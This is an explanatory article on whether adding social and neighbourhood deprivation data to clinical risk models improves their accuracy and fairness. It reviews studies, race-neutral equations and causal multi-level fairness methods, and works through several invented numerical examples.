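Two federal environmental screening tools went offline: the Environmental Protection Agency's EJScreen and the White House's Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool. EJScreen was a map that combined pollution data with census figures on poverty and race. The agency took it down on 5 February 2025, according to *EPA Removes EJScreen from Its Website* (2025) by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data. Campaign groups sued, but a judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

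Volunteers have rebuilt both tools from saved data. Environmental Health News' *Scientists restore climate justice data tool after Trump administration took it offline* reports that the White House tool was back online in under 48 hours. The copies are enough to reproduce an existing model but will become outdated unless someone updates them. The deprivation indices are less at risk because anyone can recalculate them as long as the Census Bureau keeps publishing the American Community Survey.

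Rules on asking patients about their circumstances have also changed. In March 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public insurance programmes, withdrew its guidance on health-related social needs. The guidance mainly concerned which services, such as help with housing and food, state Medicaid programmes could cover, although Schultz and colleagues describe its withdrawal as an end to CMS's endorsement of assessing individual patients. CMS's later hospital payment rule for the 2026 fiscal year affected screening more directly, by removing the social screening requirement that had taken effect in its hospital quality reporting programme in 2024. Hospitals can still ask patients about food, housing and transport, but these records are likely to become patchier now that there is less pressure to collect them.

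## Does adding social data make predictions more accurate or fairer?

Adding social data usually makes a health model slightly more accurate on average, and can make it much more accurate for people in poor areas. It does not always narrow the gaps in error rates between groups, and it improves health only if the new scores change the care people receive. Researchers often measure one of these results and draw conclusions about another.

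### Social risk scores in All of Us

In *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction*, Cromer, Hysong and colleagues (2026) built polysocial risk scores, which combine several social measures into one estimate of a person's risk. They made a separate score for each of nine chronic conditions, including asthma, diabetes and prostate cancer. Their data came from All of Us, an American government research programme with survey answers and other health data from more than 630,000 volunteers.

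The researchers' baseline model contained age, sex, how often a person saw a doctor and how extensive their records were. They then added social measures, using a form of regression that shrinks the weights of uninformative inputs. About 125,000 people had usable data on income and education, and about 54,000 of them had also answered detailed questions about topics such as discrimination, loneliness and food.

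Income and education provided most of the information about disease that the longer surveys contained. Many scores improved when they combined personal and area data. The pattern differed between diseases, as it had in an earlier All of Us study, *Relative predictive value of sociodemographic factors for chronic diseases*. A single social score for every illness would therefore probably do worse than a separate score for each.

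A 2025 version of the project, *Quantifying Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction*, also compared the scores with race. Models that combined individual and area measures often matched or outperformed models that used race and ethnicity alone. This supports the view that race stands in for social conditions, but only modestly, because the scores drew on many measures while the race models used only a few categories. The comparison also doesn't show whether race would still improve a model that already included the social score.

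The 2025 version suggests that social data could improve the prediction of about 70% of the diagnoses examined, but that figure is the share with a statistically significant link to social measures (428 of 621). In a sample of 125,000 people, even a link too weak to improve predictions noticeably can be statistically significant.

*Association and risk prediction of 19 complex diseases with polygenic scores* notes that people of higher social status have higher recorded rates of many cancers, including prostate cancer, possibly because they live longer and get more screening. A model trained on diagnoses could therefore treat poverty as protective against prostate cancer and give poor men lower risk scores, the same fault as in models that predict cost instead of need.

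The volunteers also needed several years of medical records to qualify. This mostly excluded people without a regular doctor, for whom social conditions may matter most.

### How much accuracy do social data add?

AJMC's *Social Factors May Match, Outpace Genetic Risk in Disease Prediction* (2026) describes another All of Us study, in which Biji, Asgari and colleagues condensed 413,457 participants' answers to more than 100 survey questions into a few scales, based on which answers tended to occur together. Adding these scales to models of six diseases raised the AUC by between 0.007 and 0.027. With a gain of 0.027, a model comparing 1,000 pairs of people, one with the disease and one without, ranks about 27 more pairs correctly.

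For asthma, chronic kidney disease, coronary heart disease and high cholesterol, the social scales contributed at least as much to predictions as polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants. The survey also covered smoking, which many heart-risk models already include, so the scales would add less to such a model. Participants answered the survey only once, and illness may have come before the social conditions they reported. For example, a person who lost a job because of kidney disease would make unemployment appear to predict the disease.

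AJMC calls the improvement clinically meaningful, but a change in AUC can't establish that because it doesn't show whether any patient would be treated differently. The estimate has also shrunk. The preprint, *A Scalable Framework to Integrate Social Determinants of Health*, analysed 171,614 people and put the contribution of social data to AUC at 0.03 to 0.05.

Social data also improved disease prediction in European studies. Among 743,194 people in Finland and the United Kingdom, education and polygenic scores together predicted most of 19 diseases better than either did alone. In the preprint of that study, *The impact of polygenic score and socioeconomic status in predicting risk*, the researchers called the improvements limited and warned against drawing conclusions about health equity from them. About 98% of the participants had European ancestry. I.M. Matters' *Social, genetic factors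 improve prediction of CHD risk* (2024) reports a similar improvement for heart disease among 388,224 British volunteers, 94.9% of whom were White. Samples like these can show that social data improve predictions on average, but they provide little evidence about racial gaps.

Zhao, Wood and colleagues reviewed this question for heart disease in *Social Determinants in Machine Learning Cardiovascular Disease Prediction Models* (2021). Most studies that compared models with and without social variables found that the variables improved prediction. The most common social variables were gender, race or ethnicity, marital status, occupation and income, and few models included environmental variables. Much of this evidence therefore concerns demographic data that many health models already use.

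Social data are a poor substitute for medical information. Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, predicted which of 17,857 Florida patients would be hospitalized within a year. Their 13 inputs covered social circumstances, age, sex and race but no diagnoses or test results, and the best AUC was 0.671. Several inputs carried almost no information because more than 99% of records listed smoking, alcohol and drug use as "unknown" and 99.9% had the same insurance category.

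### Small on average, large in poor areas

An invented example shows why a small gain in average accuracy can hide a large improvement for some people. Of 10,000 people, 1,000 live in deprived areas. Half the people in deprived areas have high blood pressure, as do half the people elsewhere. At any given blood pressure, living in a deprived area makes a person 1.5 times as likely to develop heart disease. One model uses only a person's blood pressure, and the other also uses the type of area they live in.

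| | People | Actual risk | Prediction without area | Prediction with area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other areas, normal blood pressure | 4,500 | 4% | 4.2% | 4% |
| Other areas, high blood pressure | 4,500 | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Deprived areas, normal blood pressure | 500 | 6% | 4.2% | 6% |
| Deprived areas, high blood pressure | 500 | 30% | 21% | 30% |

Without area as an input, the model predicts that 126 people in deprived areas will become ill, but 180 do, so it underestimates their risk by 30%. In other areas it predicts 1,134 cases and 1,080 occur, an overestimate of 5%. Adding area corrects both errors but raises the AUC only from 0.691 to 0.703, because nine-tenths of the people live outside deprived areas and blood pressure already ranks people fairly well within each kind of area. A developer who looked only at the AUC might decide that the deprivation data were not worth collecting.

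The better predictions change who gets treated only at some treatment thresholds. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, they treat the same 5,000 people with either model. If the threshold is 25%, they treat nobody with the first model, but with the second they treat the 500 people in deprived areas who have high blood pressure.

At the higher threshold, the better model also fails equalized odds badly. It detects 150 of the 180 future cases in deprived areas (83%) and none elsewhere, whereas the first model detected none in either area. The gap in detection rates grows from zero to 83 percentage points because the better model identifies the people at greatest risk.

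### Evidence from payments, intensive care and heart scores

Many health-plan payment systems give insurers more money for members whom a model expects to cost more, so that insurers have less reason to avoid sick people. In *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators into prospective risk adjustment for health plan payments*, Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues (2020) tested such models on about 1.3 million privately insured American adults. They compared ordinary regression with machine learning, each with and without social data for the member's postcode.

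Machine learning improved overall accuracy. Adding social data reduced the underestimate of costs by about 3%, or roughly $200 per person per year, in areas with high poverty, high inequality or many uninsured people. Cost is the right outcome to predict here because the payment is meant to match it. But the extra money would go to the insurer, and the study does not show that members would get more care.

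*Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (2023) compared predictions for intensive-care patients from models with and without data on the patients' communities. Adding the community data made no detectable difference to the AUC, and models that used only community data had an average AUC below 0.60. The researchers suggest that once someone is critically ill, their current condition may be more informative than the circumstances that led to it.

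Calibration improved when the researchers added social data. In a model of death in hospital, adding county health data reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.11 to 0.03 and the false-positive rate from 9% to 4%. In a model of readmission within 30 days, adding a vulnerability index reduced that gap from 0.39 to 0.35 and the false-positive rate from 35% to 27%.

These are averages over all patients, so they don't show whether the models became more accurate for people from poor areas. If a model ranks patients no better than before, it may produce fewer false positives simply because its scores are lower. It then flags fewer people and misses more of those who need help. A developer might get a similar improvement by rescaling the original scores, without any social data. The readmission model also remained badly calibrated.

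The developers of SCORE2, a heart-risk score used by European doctors, divided Europe into four regions and matched the score's predictions to the average risk in each. This kind of adjustment can be too broad, because predictions that are right on average for a region can still be wrong for a poor district within it. Chakradeo and colleagues cite Dutch research in which the score performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

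The 2026 review *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* notes that baseline risk, the starting level to which a model applies a person's risk factors, often varies between populations. A model can therefore weight those factors correctly and still predict the wrong absolute risk. The review also notes that clinicians do not routinely use social determinants to predict disease.

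### PREVENT: race out, deprivation optional

PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association introduced in November 2023, is the best-known American attempt to predict risk without using race. A calculator from 2013 had separate equations for Black and white patients. PREVENT estimates the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure over 10 or 30 years from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and similar factors. Khan and colleagues built and tested the equations on data from about 6.6 million adults (*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2024).

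A doctor can add three optional inputs: protein in the urine, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the Social Deprivation Index for the patient's postcode. Adding all three raised the AUC by 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men.

Describing PREVENT as replacing race with deprivation is therefore misleading, because the basic equations contain neither. If a doctor leaves the postcode blank, the prediction is based on age, sex and clinical facts. The index may still be useful despite the small change in AUC, since the change in the worked example was also small. Comparing predicted with observed risk in the most deprived areas, with and without the index in the model, would show whether it helps.

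A doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) says that use of PREVENT was uncommon before March 2026 and has been routine since.

### How far has medicine removed race?

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more specialties and institutions in medicine are giving up tools that use race. The developers of the calculator for vaginal birth after a Caesarean removed race from it in 2021. According to WHYY, the American Thoracic Society has urged doctors to replace race-based evaluation of lung function. WHYY also reports that many doctors may not realise how widely race-based equations affect care, because the equations are built into medical software.

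Formal guidance on removing race from medical equations has gone furthest for kidney function. International guidelines from 2024 state that equations for estimating it should not include race (Pharmacy Times, 2026). An American equation without race has existed since 2021, but health systems have adopted it unevenly (McGovern, 2026).

Specialties have different reasons for adopting race-neutral tools. The American Geriatrics Society's *E-LeNS Email Archive* (2025) lists such tools for several chronic conditions and notes that the reasons and clinical consequences vary.

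A model can drop race without adding social data, as the newer kidney equation does. Where doctors need more precision, the guidelines describe adding cystatin C as promising. Cystatin C is a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Race was a proxy for muscle in the old equation, so the right replacement was a better biological measure rather than a deprivation index.

### When leaving race out makes predictions worse

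Race can also stand in for the quality of medical records. The algorithm for predicting colorectal cancer, for example, used race to make up for uneven data on family history. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found that adding race to this algorithm also increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group.

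Among 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients in a hypothetical example, 200 in each group have a close relative with the cancer. Those patients have a 6% risk, and everyone else has a 2% risk, so 28 people in each group will develop it. Doctors have recorded this family history for 180 of the 200 white patients but only 80 of the 200 Black patients.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
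| No family history on record | 920 | 820 |
| Of these, people with an affected relative | 120 | 20 |
| Actual risk when none is on record | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Prediction without race | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Total cases predicted without race | 26 | 30 |
| Actual cases | 28 | 28 |

The model without race predicts fewer cases among Black patients, although the two groups are equally at risk. A model with race would give the right average risk for patients in each group who have no recorded family history. It would still underestimate the risk of the 120 Black patients whose affected relatives are missing from the records, because the records don't distinguish them from patients who have no affected relatives.

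*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* studied 522,105 primary care patients in two large American health systems. The availability and completeness of family histories varied by patients' sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language, so tools that rely on these histories may overlook historically underserved patients.

Deprivation data would not reliably correct for uneven records of family history. If a clinic takes poorer family histories from patients who speak little English, two patients on the same street can have records of very different quality. Recording whether anyone asked about family history would be better, and asking everyone would be better still. Until then, removing race from a model that uses family history can harm the patients it is meant to help.

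Whether prediction models should include race is still disputed. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes one side's concern that including race leads doctors to judge individuals by group averages and to treat race as biology. The other side fears that leaving it out will reduce accuracy for everyone and especially harm minority patients. Either concern can be valid, depending on the tool. Race was a poor measure of muscle in the kidney equation, but in the colorectal cancer model it provided information about missing data that no other input did.

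### Do better predictions shrink error gaps?

In the heart-disease example, a more accurate model had a larger error gap. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used synthetic patients to examine the relationship between calibration and error gaps more systematically. KAISEN is a procedure for auditing clinical models across 15 characteristics, including income, housing, insurance, race and sex. The researchers ran each of 16 disease tasks three times, for a total of 48 runs, and generated 12,000 patients for each run.

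The models used clinical inputs that correlated with the 15 characteristics, but not the characteristics themselves. For each characteristic, the audit measured the largest difference between groups in either the detection rate or the false-positive rate. Averaged over the diseases, this difference was 54 percentage points for area deprivation, 51 each for income and insurance, 27 for race, and 3 for sex.

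Testing by race and sex alone would have missed the largest gaps, which were by deprivation. But these figures come from synthetic data and are not evidence about real patients. The gaps by deprivation were largest mainly because the researchers built a socioeconomic gradient into the data and made some inputs misleading for disadvantaged people.

In experiments on repairing the models, recalibrating the scores separately for each insurance group made the predicted risks more accurate but reduced the error gap in only 19 of the 48 runs, widening it in 28 and leaving one unchanged. Setting a different threshold for each group reduced the gap in all 48 runs, by an average of 28.5 points. For diabetes, the gap fell from 54 points to 24, which is still large.

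These results are consistent with the mathematics of fairness criteria. A developer who adds social data to improve calibration has no reason to assume that gaps in error rates between groups will shrink.

Roy and colleagues also show that an audit can easily miss a gap between groups. With 8,000 people in each group, a test would miss a true difference of 5 points about a quarter of the time. The median group in their test data had only 308 people. Finding "no significant difference" for a group that small is weak evidence that the model treats it equally.

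Real studies face the same difficulty. Gou and colleagues treat a model as unfair if one group's rate of missed cases is less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times another's. Their test set had about 225 hospitalisations in total. If Hispanic patients were hospitalised at the average rate, they accounted for about 17 of these, and missing two or three more could change the model's rating from fair to unfair.

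KAISEN also includes a diagnostic meant to tell whether a gap comes from misleading inputs or bad labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases when given a correct list of the inputs that were proxies for disadvantage. With the wrong list, it missed all 48 cases caused by misleading inputs and gave no warning. Developers working with real records rarely have a complete list of proxies.

### From a better score to better health

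Net benefit is one way to estimate whether a better score would lead to better decisions. It counts the people whom a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the treatment threshold. A threshold of 25% implies that treating one person who would have become ill justifies treating three who would not, so each unnecessary treatment offsets a third of the benefit of treating one person who would have become ill.

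In the heart-disease example, whether adding the area is useful depends on the threshold for selecting people. At 20%, it changes nothing because both models select the same people. At 25%, the model with the area correctly selects 150 people and unnecessarily selects 350, for a net benefit of about 33 cases per 10,000 people. The model without it selects nobody, so its net benefit is zero.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) applies this approach to lung cancer. It compares a model without deprivation, a model that includes it, and a combination of models tailored to each fifth of the population, ranked by deprivation. Choosing a threshold means trading off net benefit for the most deprived fifth against net benefit overall, and the AUC does not show this trade-off.

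Even net benefit is calculated on the assumption that patients receive the treatment and that it works equally well for everyone. The large studies of social scores analysed existing records, and the scores didn't change anyone's care, so these studies provide evidence only about prediction.

The clearest evidence that correcting a score can change care comes from kidney transplants, and it involves no social data. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the old equation for estimating kidney function raised Black patients' results by about 16%. American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate of 18 to 20.9, so the patient did not yet qualify.

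In 2023 the national transplant network required hospitals to identify all Black candidates on their waiting lists and assess whether they qualified for extra waiting time. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings were changed over the following year, and that the changes were associated with a significantly higher rate of transplants from deceased donors. A later national study, described in Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, also linked the policy to more transplants for Black patients.

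Neither study was a randomised experiment, but waiting time directly affects a candidate's priority, so the policy plausibly caused much of the increase. ConsultantLive reports that transplants for people of other races did not fall. Since the supply of organs is limited, this could be because total transplants rose or because the loss was spread thinly over a much larger group.

The policy helped patients by moving them up the waiting list. If hospitals had adopted the new equation only for future patients and left the old waiting times alone, the estimates would have improved but patients already waiting would have gained nothing. The policy did not help people who had never joined the list. A doctor quoted by ConsultantLive says getting onto it is the remaining obstacle for Black patients and others.

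## How can a model be made fair to a neighbourhood as well as to a person?

A developer can estimate how much of a person's score comes from disadvantage, their own and their neighbourhood's, and then subtract the part that seems unfair. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (Mhasawade and Chunara, 2021) sets out a method for this. It works in simulations, where the researchers know what causes what. In practice it needs an accurate map of causes, which few developers have. It can also lower the scores of people who need help.

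### The same person in another group

The method, like the earlier one for kidney disease, uses causal graphs. A mediator is a variable on the route from a cause to its effect. If a motorway pollutes the air and the pollution causes asthma, pollution is a mediator. A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Poverty is a confounder in this example if poor families are more likely both to live beside the motorway and to have damp homes that cause asthma.

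*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses causal graphs to define fairness towards an individual. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different demographic group. Changing the group also changes whatever the group affects. If race affects income and income affects blood pressure, the counterfactual patient has a different income and blood pressure.

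One way to satisfy this definition is to use only inputs that the sensitive attribute does not affect. That can leave a health model with very little information. Age would remain, but income, neighbourhood and blood pressure might all have to be excluded.

Developers also have to decide what the counterfactual person is like. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that they must choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge which are closest to the real one. Two developers could disagree about whether a Black patient would have grown up on the same street if born white, and so get different results from the same data.

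A change of neighbourhood is easier to define because people do move. Tang and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which help with moving house led to better physical health. Experiments like this can measure the effect of moving, but not the effect of improving the old neighbourhood, because people who move also leave behind friends, schools and sometimes jobs.

### Fair and unfair paths

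Counterfactual fairness treats the whole effect of a sensitive attribute as unfair, but *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) argues that some of the effect may be acceptable. Its example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they more often applied to departments with low admission rates.

Suppose one department admits 50% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. Of 100 men, 80 apply to the first department and 20 to the second, so 44 get in. Of 100 women, 20 apply to the first and 80 to the second, so 26 get in. Under counterfactual fairness, the whole gap of 18 percentage points is unfair, because changing an applicant's sex would also change their likely choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam regard that choice as a fair path, so they would find no unfairness. Someone who thinks schools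 steer girls away from certain subjects might disagree.

A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's effect on another that travels along chosen paths in a causal graph. Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires a decision to stay the same when the sensitive attribute changes only along the unfair paths. In a linear model, where each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes, the developer can calculate this effect simply by multiplying the weights along each unfair path and adding the products.

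Some earlier methods removed unfair effects by averaging over every variable on an unfair path, which discards information about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam correct those variables instead. If discrimination has raised someone's blood pressure by 5 points, their method subtracts those 5 points and keeps the rest of the reading.

### Adding the neighbourhood

Two people can have the same race and the same experience of discrimination but live in very different places. Mhasawade and Chunara therefore call a decision fair when it would have been the same if the person had received advantaged treatment at both the individual and neighbourhood levels.

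The paper illustrates the idea with smoking. A neighbourhood's socioeconomic status can affect its residents' smoking both directly and through the racial discrimination they experience. The table shows the variables in the paper's general graph and adds stress as an example of a personal factor.

| Variable | Example | Direct causes in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood attribute | Socioeconomic disadvantage | None |
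| Other neighbourhood conditions | Local services | Neighbourhood attribute |
| Personal attribute | Perceived racial discrimination | Neighbourhood attribute, other neighbourhood conditions |
| Other personal factor | Stress | Neighbourhood attribute, personal attribute |
| Outcome | Smoking | Other neighbourhood conditions, personal attribute, other personal factor |

The arrow in this graph shows that the neighbourhood attribute affects the personal attribute. Most work on intersectional fairness generally ignores such effects, although it considers several sensitive attributes at once.

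In the researchers' derivation, the unfair paths are those that pass through the personal factor, which is stress in this example. They assume that the other paths are fair. The unfair effect is then the difference between two averages:

unfair effect = E[Y(a′, P(n′), I(a, n))] − E[Y(a′, P(n′), I(a′, n′))]

Here Y is the outcome, P is the other neighbourhood conditions and I is the personal factor. The letters a and n stand for disadvantage at the personal and neighbourhood levels, and a′ and n′ for advantage at those levels. In the first average, people have the stress that both disadvantages would cause, and in the second they have the stress they would feel with neither. Everything else that affects smoking stays at its advantaged value in both, so the difference between the averages isolates the effect that passes through stress.

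A developer can estimate this effect from data only if no unmeasured factor causes both the neighbourhood attribute and the personal attribute. The neighbourhood attribute must also not depend on the personal attribute or on the other personal factor.

The algorithm first fits an equation for each variable that predicts it from its direct causes. It then uses the weights in these equations to calculate the effect along the unfair paths, and subtracts a fraction β of that effect from the prediction. β ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction).

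### An example with four people

Suppose that discrimination raises stress by 0.5, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood raises it by 0.4, and each unit of stress raises a person's smoking score by 0.6. The unfair effect of having both disadvantages is:

0.6 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.54

Correcting for discrimination alone removes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and leaves 0.24, the part that comes from the neighbourhood. The table applies this to four people who would each have a stress level of 1.0 without either disadvantage. It leaves out the fair influences on smoking.

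| Discrimination | Disadvantaged neighbourhood | Stress | Original score | Corrected for discrimination | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Yes | No | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.9 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

People's scores can still differ after the correction. Suppose a fifth person had both disadvantages and was also under stress from a bereavement, with a total stress level of 2.9. Their original score would be 1.74 and their fully corrected score 1.20, which would still include the part due to the bereavement. With β at 0.5, the correction would remove 0.27, leaving a score of 1.47.

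The amount subtracted has to depend on each person's disadvantages. Mhasawade and Chunara's formula for the fair prediction, as printed, subtracts the full effect from everyone. In this example, that would reduce the four original scores to 0.06, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.60, and the gap between the first and last person would still be 0.54. Chiappa and Gillam's version avoids this problem by subtracting only for people in the disadvantaged group.

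The calculation of the 0.54 does not use the arrow from neighbourhood to discrimination, because the counterfactual changes both disadvantages at once. But a city needs that arrow to estimate what improving the neighbourhood alone would achieve. Suppose that living in the disadvantaged neighbourhood raises a person's chance of experiencing discrimination by 30 percentage points. Improving the neighbourhood would then lower residents' smoking scores by 0.24 through its direct effect on stress, and by a further 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 on average because fewer of them would experience discrimination, for a total of 0.33. Adding the 0.33 to the 0.30 for discrimination would count the 0.09 twice.

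### Tests on simulated people and on incomes

Mhasawade and Chunara tested the method in ten simulations of 2,000 people each. They generated the data from their own graph, with a yes-or-no outcome and weights drawn at random from ranges that guaranteed an unfair effect. They then changed people's attributes to create counterfactual data and measured the average difference between predictions on the original and counterfactual data, which should be close to zero for a fair model.

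The difference stayed high, at about 0.7 to 0.9, when the researchers corrected only for the personal attribute and when they treated the neighbourhood attribute as a personal one, either alone or together with the personal attribute. Only the correction that represented both levels brought the difference close to zero. The researchers calculated effects on an odds scale, so these figures do not translate directly into percentage points.

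As expected, correcting for one attribute leaves the effect of the other. The result for two attributes treated as personal is harder to understand. If the two graphs differ only in the arrow between the attributes, the formula gives the same unfair effect for both, because it does not include that arrow. The paper does not explain the difference, so this comparison is weak evidence that a developer needs to model the two levels separately.

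The full correction reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 91.5%. The researchers call this a slight drop, but it raised the error rate by more than half, from 5.5% to 8.5%. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because the recorded outcomes include the effects of unfair treatment, which the corrected predictions leave out.

The second test used Adult, the census dataset with no addresses, to predict whether 48,842 people earned more than $50,000. Mhasawade and Chunara used nationality in place of a neighbourhood because they reasoned that it can affect the social influences and resources around a person. They also counted marital status as a sensitive attribute. The estimated unfair effect was 3.716 when they considered only sex, and 10.65 when they included paths from nationality. Accuracy was 78.87% after correcting for sex alone and 77.92% after correcting at both levels.

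Both results are weaker than they look. About 76% of people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate. The dataset also stores nationality as a code number, and the researchers took the most common code, 39, as the advantaged value. If their model treated the code as a quantity, the size of the unfair effect partly depends on the order in which someone numbered the countries.

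In both tests, the researchers assumed they knew the causal graph and used it to correct the predictions and to generate the counterfactual data. The tests therefore show that the calculation works when the graph is right, but not how well it works when the graph is wrong. Neither test used health records or real neighbourhoods.

### When subtraction takes help away

The corrected score estimates what would have happened to a person under fairer conditions. That can be useful to an employer or university that wants to judge applicants without penalising them for past disadvantage. But a health service usually needs to know what will happen to a patient under existing conditions.

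Mhasawade and Chunara suggest that algorithms for allocating services to predicted smokers could take the neighbourhood into account. In the example above, the person with both disadvantages has the highest risk of smoking, but the full correction gives that person the same score as someone with neither. If a clinic offered help to those with the highest scores, the correction would take help away from people in the disadvantaged neighbourhood.

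The same problem affects another of Mhasawade and Chunara's examples. They cite research on patients who had been in hospital with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Patients from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to return to hospital than others with the same individual risk factors. Mhasawade and Chunara want decisions about follow-up care to reflect this difference. Adding the neighbourhood to the model would do that, but subtracting its effect from the predicted risk would hide the difference.

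Subtracting the unfair effect helps disadvantaged patients when unfair conditions have made the label too low. In the invented care programme described earlier, poor access lowered the cost of someone with five illnesses from $10,000 to $8,000. The unfair effect was therefore −$2,000, and subtracting it raises the score back to $10,000. With the right correction at each level of illness, the programme would rank people by number of illnesses. Predicting illness directly would produce the same ranking with far fewer assumptions.

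Health services can also use the unfair effect without subtracting it. If most of the effect on smoking came from the neighbourhood, a city would have a reason to spend money there. Mhasawade and Chunara also propose this use, which avoids the risk of lowering anyone's priority for care.

### What the graph has to get right

Researchers disagree on where a neighbourhood belongs in a causal graph. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) offers a simplified graph, the Standard Fairness Model, in which developers sort variables into groups instead of drawing every arrow. The groups include confounders, which the sensitive attribute does not affect, and mediators, which it may affect. The paper gives postcode as an example of a confounder. But if race has limited where people can live, as it did under redlining, the neighbourhood is a mediator. A developer who treats it as a confounder will leave the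 effect that race has through neighbourhood out of the estimate.

Mhasawade and Chunara's condition also rules out an arrow from the personal attribute to the neighbourhood. They partly avoid the problem by using perceived discrimination instead of race, since a neighbourhood can affect how much discrimination its residents experience. But a landlord who turns a family away because of their race discriminates against them and affects where they live. In that case the arrow runs from discrimination to neighbourhood, and the condition fails.

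Hidden confounders can also make the correction too large or too small. Suppose people with insecure jobs are more likely both to live in the disadvantaged neighbourhood and to feel stressed, but the data do not record job security. An analyst might then estimate the neighbourhood's effect on stress at 0.4 when it is really 0.1. The true unfair effect would be 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.36, so a correction of 0.54 would remove 50% more than it should.

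The method also assumes that effects are linear, meaning that a disadvantage changes the personal factor by the same amount for everyone. In the care programme, the effect of poor access was $2,000 for someone with five illnesses and $1,600 for someone with four, but a simple linear model would use a single figure for both. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) notes that the shortcut of replacing an attribute's value along an unfair path gives the right counterfactual in a linear model but not in a non-linear one.

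Models of yes-or-no outcomes are not linear in probability either. If the 0.54 were on the log-odds scale that such models commonly use, removing it would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 37%, but would lower a risk of 5% only to 3%.

Even a perfect graph does not show which paths are unfair. Mhasawade and Chunara's derivation treats the path from neighbourhood disadvantage through local services to the outcome as fair, but many population-health researchers would say that poor local services are an injustice a model should reveal. If this path raised the smoking score by another 0.2, counting it as unfair would increase the unfair total from 0.54 to 0.74. The derivation also treats the direct effect of the personal attribute as fair, whereas Chiappa and Gillam treat it as unfair in their worked model.

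Mhasawade and Chunara say that choosing the unfair paths takes expert knowledge and possibly discussion among policymakers, lawyers and computer scientists. Because these choices can change the result so much, a developer should repeat the calculation for each plausible graph and set of unfair paths. In the smoking example, the estimates would range from 0.36 to 0.74, and a reader could see that 0.54 was one of several defensible answers.

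### Why the method excludes average income

Mhasawade and Chunara distinguish characteristics of places that summarise facts about the residents, such as median household income, from those that do not, such as regulations or a political regime. They allow only the second kind as sensitive attributes, because the first kind can create loops in the causal graph, which their method does not permit. For example, a resident's income affects the neighbourhood average, which may in turn affect residents' incomes.

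This restriction conflicts with their own smoking example, in which the sensitive attribute is the neighbourhood's socioeconomic status, normally a summary of residents' income, education and work. The line between the two kinds of characteristic is also unclear. Their permitted characteristics include a community's income inequality, which researchers calculate from residents' incomes.

Taken literally, the restriction would exclude the deprivation indices that American health researchers use most, because they all combine facts about residents. Tang and colleagues define a social determinant more broadly, accepting such summaries for areas with independent boundaries. Developers who want to satisfy both the restriction and this definition would have to choose variables such as a clean-air rule or a school funding formula.

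The restriction is probably stricter than necessary for scoring one person at a time. In an area of 4,000 people, raising one resident's income by $40,000 increases the average by only $10. Developers can also use an index from earlier years, which a person's current income cannot affect. This removes the loop but not the confounding, because people's past incomes influenced both where they live now and how healthy they are.

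### When residents and neighbourhoods shape each other

Causal methods usually assume no interference, which means that changing one person's circumstances does not affect anyone else's outcome. Tang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for neighbourhoods, because a change in one person's income can alter the neighbourhood's socioeconomic status, which affects the neighbours.

One person usually has a tiny effect on a neighbourhood, but a policy can change many people's circumstances at once. Suppose a city gives 1,000 of a neighbourhood's 4,000 residents an extra $4,000 a year, which raises the average income there by $1,000. The other 3,000 residents may benefit if new shops open, or suffer if rents rise. A model that assumes no interference would predict no change for them, so its estimate of the policy's effect would be wrong.

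The objection therefore matters more for deciding how to improve a neighbourhood than for predicting one resident's health. It weakens one of the main reasons for using multi-level fairness, that it could help governments compare changes to places with changes to individuals.

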